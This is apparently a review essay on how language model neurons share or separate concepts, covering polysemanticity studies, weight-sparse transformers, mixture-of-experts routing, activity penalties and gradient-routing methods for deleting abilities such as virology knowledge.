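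In all nine models tested, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a word made activity more similar than sharing a meaning did. In LLaMA-2-70B, for example, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. The effect weakened in later layers of GPT-2, presumably because earlier layers had already determined which meaning applied.

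A standard polysemanticity score would count many of these responses as evidence of mixing. About 57% of the input pairs that activated high-scoring neurons shared a word form. The dataset contains only words with several meanings, so the figure would be lower for ordinary text. But most polysemantic neurons kept that label after Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the score in GPT-2. The correction removed the label from 6.5% of them in one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. It covered only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word, so the true share could be higher.

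Dictionaries have the same problem. Between 18% and 36% of the entries active on these words in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M responded about equally to both meanings, and the share was nearly the same in a GPT-2 dictionary four times as large. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret such entries as detectors of word forms, but this does not fit all of them. One entry treated both meanings alike for 232 different words and was active on 47.5% of all inputs, which is too often to identify any particular word. A neuron or entry that doesn't distinguish two meanings of "bank" may track the word, or it may track something unrelated to either meaning.

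### Which theory's assumptions hold in training?

Developers usually train language models with weight decay, as the energy account requires, but they don't usually penalize activity explicitly or force it to stay non-negative. The residual stream can take either sign, and in Llama models each MLP neuron multiplies the output of a smooth variant of the ReLU by another number that can be negative. Later layers and the softmax provide non-linear read-outs, so the toy models are the closer match, although they assume independent sources and squared error. Weight decay could make a layer drop its surplus sources, as it did in Liu and colleagues' toy experiment, but the lengths of the token directions in the output layer show no sign of this.

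### Sources that may have their own neurons

In the toy models, an important or frequent source can have its own dimension while the other sources share dimensions. Do important or frequent sources in language models have their own neurons?

The best evidence that they do comes from *circuits*, small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They ranked the MLP neurons by an estimate of their effect on the choice, kept the top ones, and set the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of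 that preference.

The neuron circuit was about as small as the best circuit built from dictionary entries, even though dictionaries are meant to find simpler units than neurons. Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries, partly because they tested them against the coordinates of the MLP's output to the residual stream instead of its neurons. Circuits built from output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. If sources were unrelated to the neuron axes, there would be little reason for neurons to do so much better than output coordinates.

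This shows that the code is partly aligned with neurons, which is a weaker claim than one source per neuron. Each of the 200 neurons may do something quite different in sentences that the test did not include. Grammatical number also matters in a large share of English sentences, and the toy models predict dedicated neurons for such sources. On a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as going from the city to its state. Changing the activity of these neurons changed the model's answer. Small sets are expected both if each source has several neurons of its own and if sources share neurons in overlapping groups, as in the toy network where each of 100 sources used five to seven of the 50 neurons.

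Some neurons look single-source when examined individually, like the one for units of time. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) gives a rough idea of how unusual they are, using neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had already matched to single concepts. For each neuron, it calculates how strongly the output weights promote every token in the vocabulary, then takes the kurtosis of those numbers, which is high when a few tokens stand out. Only about 10% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 5% in OLMo, had a kurtosis as high as the median single-concept neuron. This measure doesn't cover what activates a neuron, and it would miss a neuron devoted to something that no small set of tokens expresses, such as sarcasm.

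Ait Hou and Hwa also found neurons that distinguish the meanings of a word, though these were less than 1% of the total. In GPT-2, they set the neurons that preferred one meaning to their average activity. The model then became worse at predicting text with that meaning, but little or no worse at predicting text with the other meaning. This shows that the neurons are selective between two meanings of one word, but Ait Hou and Hwa did not check whether they also respond to unrelated sources.

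Outside language, *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the neurons in trained MLPs each specialised in a single cluster of the data. In two experiments, keeping only these neurons and refitting the read-out preserved most of the full network's performance. Each input belonged to only one cluster, whereas most concepts in a text appear alongside others.

None of these studies tests the toy models' prediction about which sources get their own neurons. A test would rank a language model's sources by frequency and by effect on the loss, then check whether the top-ranked sources are the ones with dedicated neurons.

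## Can training give sources their own neurons, and does that make them easier to remove?

Developers sometimes want a trained network to lose one ability, such as detailed knowledge of viruses, but keep the rest. They can try to find the neurons or directions that carry the ability and set them to zero. How well this works depends on what else those neurons and directions carry.

### What a deletion damages

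In the three-spoke code, brightness lies along (1, 0), size along (−0.5, 0.87) and speed along (−0.5, −0.87). Setting the first neuron to zero removes brightness completely but also damages the other two sources. If only size is active, with value 1, the activity changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87) and the reading of size falls from 1 to 0.75. If size and speed are both 1, the activity changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), so both disappear. Setting only the second neuron to zero leaves brightness intact, but size and speed then produce the same activity, so no read-out can distinguish them.

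Deleting a direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it. Here this does the same damage as deleting the first neuron, because brightness lies on that neuron's axis. Rotating the code would not help, because every other source would still lose ¼ of its reading. That fraction is the square of its overlap with the deleted direction, which rotation does not change. If two perpendicular sources are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, deleting one source's direction leaves the other's reading unchanged, although deleting either neuron would halve both readings. Clean removal therefore needs perpendicular directions, and if each source also has its own neuron, it is obvious which neuron to delete.

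In a large layer, the damage from one deletion is small but widespread. If d directions of length one are spread evenly over m dimensions, the fractions lost by the other sources add up to d/m − 1. With 10,000 sources in 1,000 dimensions, the total is 9, but each source loses only 0.09%. An ability usually involves many sources, though. Deleting 100 independent directions from the same layer would remove about 9% of each remaining source's reading on average. Doubling the width to 2,000 would reduce this to about 4%.

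One could also delete only a source's read-out. This harms nothing else, but the layer still carries the source, and a little retraining can restore the read-out. Good tests of removal therefore measure both how much the deletion damages the rest of the network and how quickly retraining restores the deleted ability.

### Wider layers with fewer connections

Both theories imply that more neurons should reduce the need to share, but single neurons became less selective as ordinary language models grew. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) combined extra width with a limit on connections. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand stayed nonzero. The models also kept only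 about a quarter of the activities at each point where activity was limited.

To measure separation, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the quotation mark that closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The string task needed two MLP neurons, one that detected an opening quote and one that distinguished single from double quotes, plus one attention head to carry the answer forward. Some units in these circuits had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

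Making the weights sparser at a fixed width gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and a lower loss. The width result is consistent with extra neurons relieving a shortage, and the limit on connections acts as a penalty on weights. But the energy theorems do not explain this result, because they assume a penalty on squared weights, and a sparsity penalty on weights did not separate sources in Whittington and colleagues' simulations.

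Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so scattered non-zero weights waste most of their capacity.

Deleting a circuit severely damaged its own task, so the model had no good substitute for it, but this test does not measure whether the other 19 tasks survive. Two smaller checks give some indication by measuring loss over the whole training distribution. Zeroing the query channel in the string circuit raised this loss by only 0.00015 nats per token (the nat is the usual unit of a language model's loss). Zeroing one attention layer's contribution to the channel that tracks list nesting depth raised it by 0.004, about 27 times as much. Both increases are small, but each came from zeroing a single component, and an average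 over all code can stay low even when a rare task is badly damaged.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of circuits. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights had individual meanings, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This makes it easier to see what removing a weight would affect, but a weight with a clear meaning can still belong to several circuits.

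### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several small MLPs, called experts, and a router network that selects which experts run on each token. This lets the layer have more neurons without using them all at once. Sources handled by experts that never run together can't interfere with each other.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this with a toy model of 100 sources. It compared one layer of 20 dimensions with layers that split the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The undivided layer packed the most sources into each dimension. The divided layers stayed close to one source per dimension, and sources overlapped less as the number of experts increased.

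The divided layers also had a higher loss, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. They had less overlap largely because they carried fewer sources, not because they had more dimensions, since the total number of dimensions was the same. A divided layer also loses part of the input when the input contains sources that belong to different experts and the router picks only one of those experts.

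Real mixture-of-experts models usually have more neurons than a dense model that uses the same compute per token. *The Expert Strikes Back* compared twelve models on 58 concepts and found that neurons in experts were more selective than neurons in dense models, and that the gap grew as the router used a smaller share of the experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, had less selective neurons than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Size alone does not explain the pattern. OLMoE and the dense OLMo-7B both have about seven billion parameters, but OLMoE, which uses one billion per token, had more selective neurons.

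The comparison probably favors the experts. For each concept, the researchers chose the best expert in the whole model and tested it only on tokens the router had sent there, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. They also measured how much an expert contributed to predicted words, but did not delete the expert to see what changed.

Even if the neurons within an expert are cleaner, the expert as a whole can still mix subjects. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) took the 20 dictionary entries that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert and sorted their descriptions into about 50 topics. If each expert had a single subject, all 20 entries would fall under one topic. They covered 11.3 topics on average in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts were somewhat coherent, but deleting one would still affect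 many unrelated subjects.

Lasy and colleagues offer an explanation taken from the toy models. In their view, a mixture-of-experts layer eases the shortage of neurons but has far fewer experts than topics. Topics therefore have to share experts, and unrelated topics interfere less when they do because they rarely occur together. They also blame a common training penalty that makes the router use all experts equally. If a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router can satisfy the penalty only by spreading each topic over many experts.

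Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, changed the router to counter this spreading. Their model picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in it must use experts from that pool. They also balanced the use of experts over many documents at once. They trained this model and an ordinary mixture-of-experts model for comparison on a trillion tokens, each with 14 billion parameters, of which one billion were used per token.

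They then kept only the experts most relevant to one subject, such as mathematics or history, and discarded the rest:

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, ordinary routing | Drop in accuracy, document pools |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| 12.5% | about 15 points | about 3 points |

With all experts in place, the new model scored 42.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 42.4% for the ordinary one. It did slightly worse on some other tests, such as school mathematics problems, where it scored 12.0% against 13.9%. Both models had the same number of neurons, so capacity can't explain the difference. The rule about documents imposed the grouping, and neither theory includes such a rule.

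This experiment is the reverse of removal. It shows that a model can keep its ability in one subject without most of the other experts. But the model might still need the experts it uses for mathematics to handle other subjects, and it might still be able to do some mathematics with the remaining experts. Wang and colleagues suggest future work on switching off experts for risky subjects.

### A price on activity

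Few language models have been trained with an explicit price on activity. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built one from units whose values stay between 0 and 1, with one penalty on total activity and another on values far from both 0 and 1. The second penalty adds up v(1 − v) for each value v, and its average for a unit is

μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the unit's average value. A useful detector that switches cleanly between 0 and 1 has a penalty of zero, but so does a unit stuck at 0. Training often took the easier route and produced dead units, and the quality of the model collapsed.

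Oskin fixed this by requiring each unit's activity to vary by a minimum amount. The model then matched a conventional one in quality, and 78% of the inputs to its MLP units were clean detectors that responded to context. By Oskin's measure, edits in the deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to conventional neurons. Also penalizing units for being active together reduced one concept from a circuit of 562 units to a single editable unit.

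These results match the energy account only loosely, because Oskin penalized total activity instead of squared activity and added several other constraints. Abstract concepts also remained spread over many units. The extra penalty on joint activity discourages the reuse of parts, which may make the model worse at handling unfamiliar combinations, but Oskin did not measure this. The local edits are encouraging for removal, but Oskin tested changing a concept's effect, which is easier than erasing an ability so that retraining can't quickly restore it.

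Another attempt to encourage separation was less successful. Roland and colleagues describe an experiment in which Golechha and colleagues penalized connections between clusters of neurons. The circuits became smaller, but the clusters did not become more specialized by task.

### Gradient routing

A developer can also decide in advance where the network will store an ability. During training, each example produces a *gradient*, the set of changes to the weights that would reduce the error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked parts of the gradient depending on the example, so that chosen data changed only chosen parts of the network.

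They first trained an autoencoder on handwritten digits, using a code of 32 numbers. During training, digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first half of the code and digits 5 to 9 only the second, and a penalty on absolute activity encouraged the halves to specialize. A new decoder given only the second half could redraw 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary autoencoder trained on only one of the two groups can redraw the other group well, so this separation does not happen automatically.

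In a language model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words and word pieces about virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The table gives the rise in loss.

| Text | Right after deletion | After repair and brief relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.69 | 0.18 |
| General web pages | 1.94 | 0.03 |

Deleting the neurons initially harmed the model's performance on general text even more than on virology. Training on ordinary web pages for 32 steps repaired most of the damage and left virology worse affected than general text, which remained true even after the researchers retrained the model on two virology examples. The initial damage probably occurred because the chosen neurons took part in every prediction during training, so the rest of the network came to depend on them.

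In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by switching the dedicated part off whenever the model trained on text labelled as safe to keep, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, then set them to zero after training.

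At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than models trained without the biology articles. Its general ability fell slightly, about as much as if training compute had been cut by 5%. Relearning biology took 92 million tokens, the same as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. After a standard method for suppressing knowledge in a trained model, relearning took only 13 million.

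Routing can beat leaving the data out because labels are incomplete and some biology appears in articles about other subjects. Once the labelled examples have made the dedicated neurons useful for biology, unlabelled biology examples mostly change those neurons too. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. It can also capture more than the developer intended. When they routed the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas" also aligned with it, so deleting the coordinate would probably affect those words too.

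In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several removable abilities in one model. Each layer has a large core that is always on and a small extra module for each ability. They scored the results by *compute ratio*, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, the core subjects scored 0.94 and a subject whose module was on scored 0.95 on average, both close to an ordinary model's score of 1. With its module off, one subject fell to 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 scored by a model that had never seen those stories. Both scores are still high because most of what it takes to predict a story is general English.

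The method also worked on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It took no more compute than training one ordinary model and added at most 10% to the active MLP parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, subjects scored 0.60 with their modules turned off, compared with 0.85 for models trained without the labelled examples.

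With complete labels, Roland and colleagues did about as well without routing by freezing a model trained on the core data and adding a small trainable adapter for each ability. Unlike the modules, though, the adapters interfered with each other when several were on at once. DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own MLP with no shared core, did badly on rare domains because each MLP had to learn basic language from little data. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, it also failed to remove an ability unless every relevant example had a label.

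Neither theory describes these methods, because the developer assigns data to neurons instead of leaving the allocation to a trade-off. The methods also fall far short of giving each source its own neuron. A virology module must carry many sources, but they can share its neurons freely because the developer will delete them together. Similarly, in the toy models, deleting the dimension shared by an opposite pair removes both sources without harming any others. Removal depends on the sources to be deleted not sharing neurons with the sources to be kept.

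Even if training separated sources perfectly, removing one could still harm useful abilities. If vaccine research and weapons research both depend on the same facts about viruses, deleting those facts harms both. Roland and colleagues list such entangled abilities as a problem for every method of this kind.

### Does extra capacity make removal cleaner?

None of these experiments varied capacity alone while measuring removal. Shilov and colleagues came closest. They trained models with 8 to 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, routed Spanish to a dedicated part of the network of fixed size, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They measured how much the rest of the network learned from the unlabelled Spanish. In the largest model, 144 million unlabelled tokens had the same effect as about one million tokens in ordinary training, a leak of 0.7%. Smaller models leaked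 more.

Easing the shortage of neurons would produce this result, but the larger models also trained on more data, and the dedicated part made up a smaller share of them. Roland and colleagues found a similar trend, with deleted abilities falling further behind as models grew. But they suggest this happens because larger models learn more that is specific to each subject, so deletion removes more. Their test with 4 to 20 subjects doesn't settle the cause either. Removal became slightly less complete as subjects were added, but each new subject brought its own module, and the same amount of training data was split among more subjects.

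One could test this directly by training networks of several widths on the same data, deleting the same ability from each, and comparing the damage to everything else. If sources are spread evenly and their number stays fixed, the damage should shrink as the layer widens and vanish once there are as many dimensions as sources. If wider networks use the extra dimensions to carry more sources, the damage may hardly shrink.
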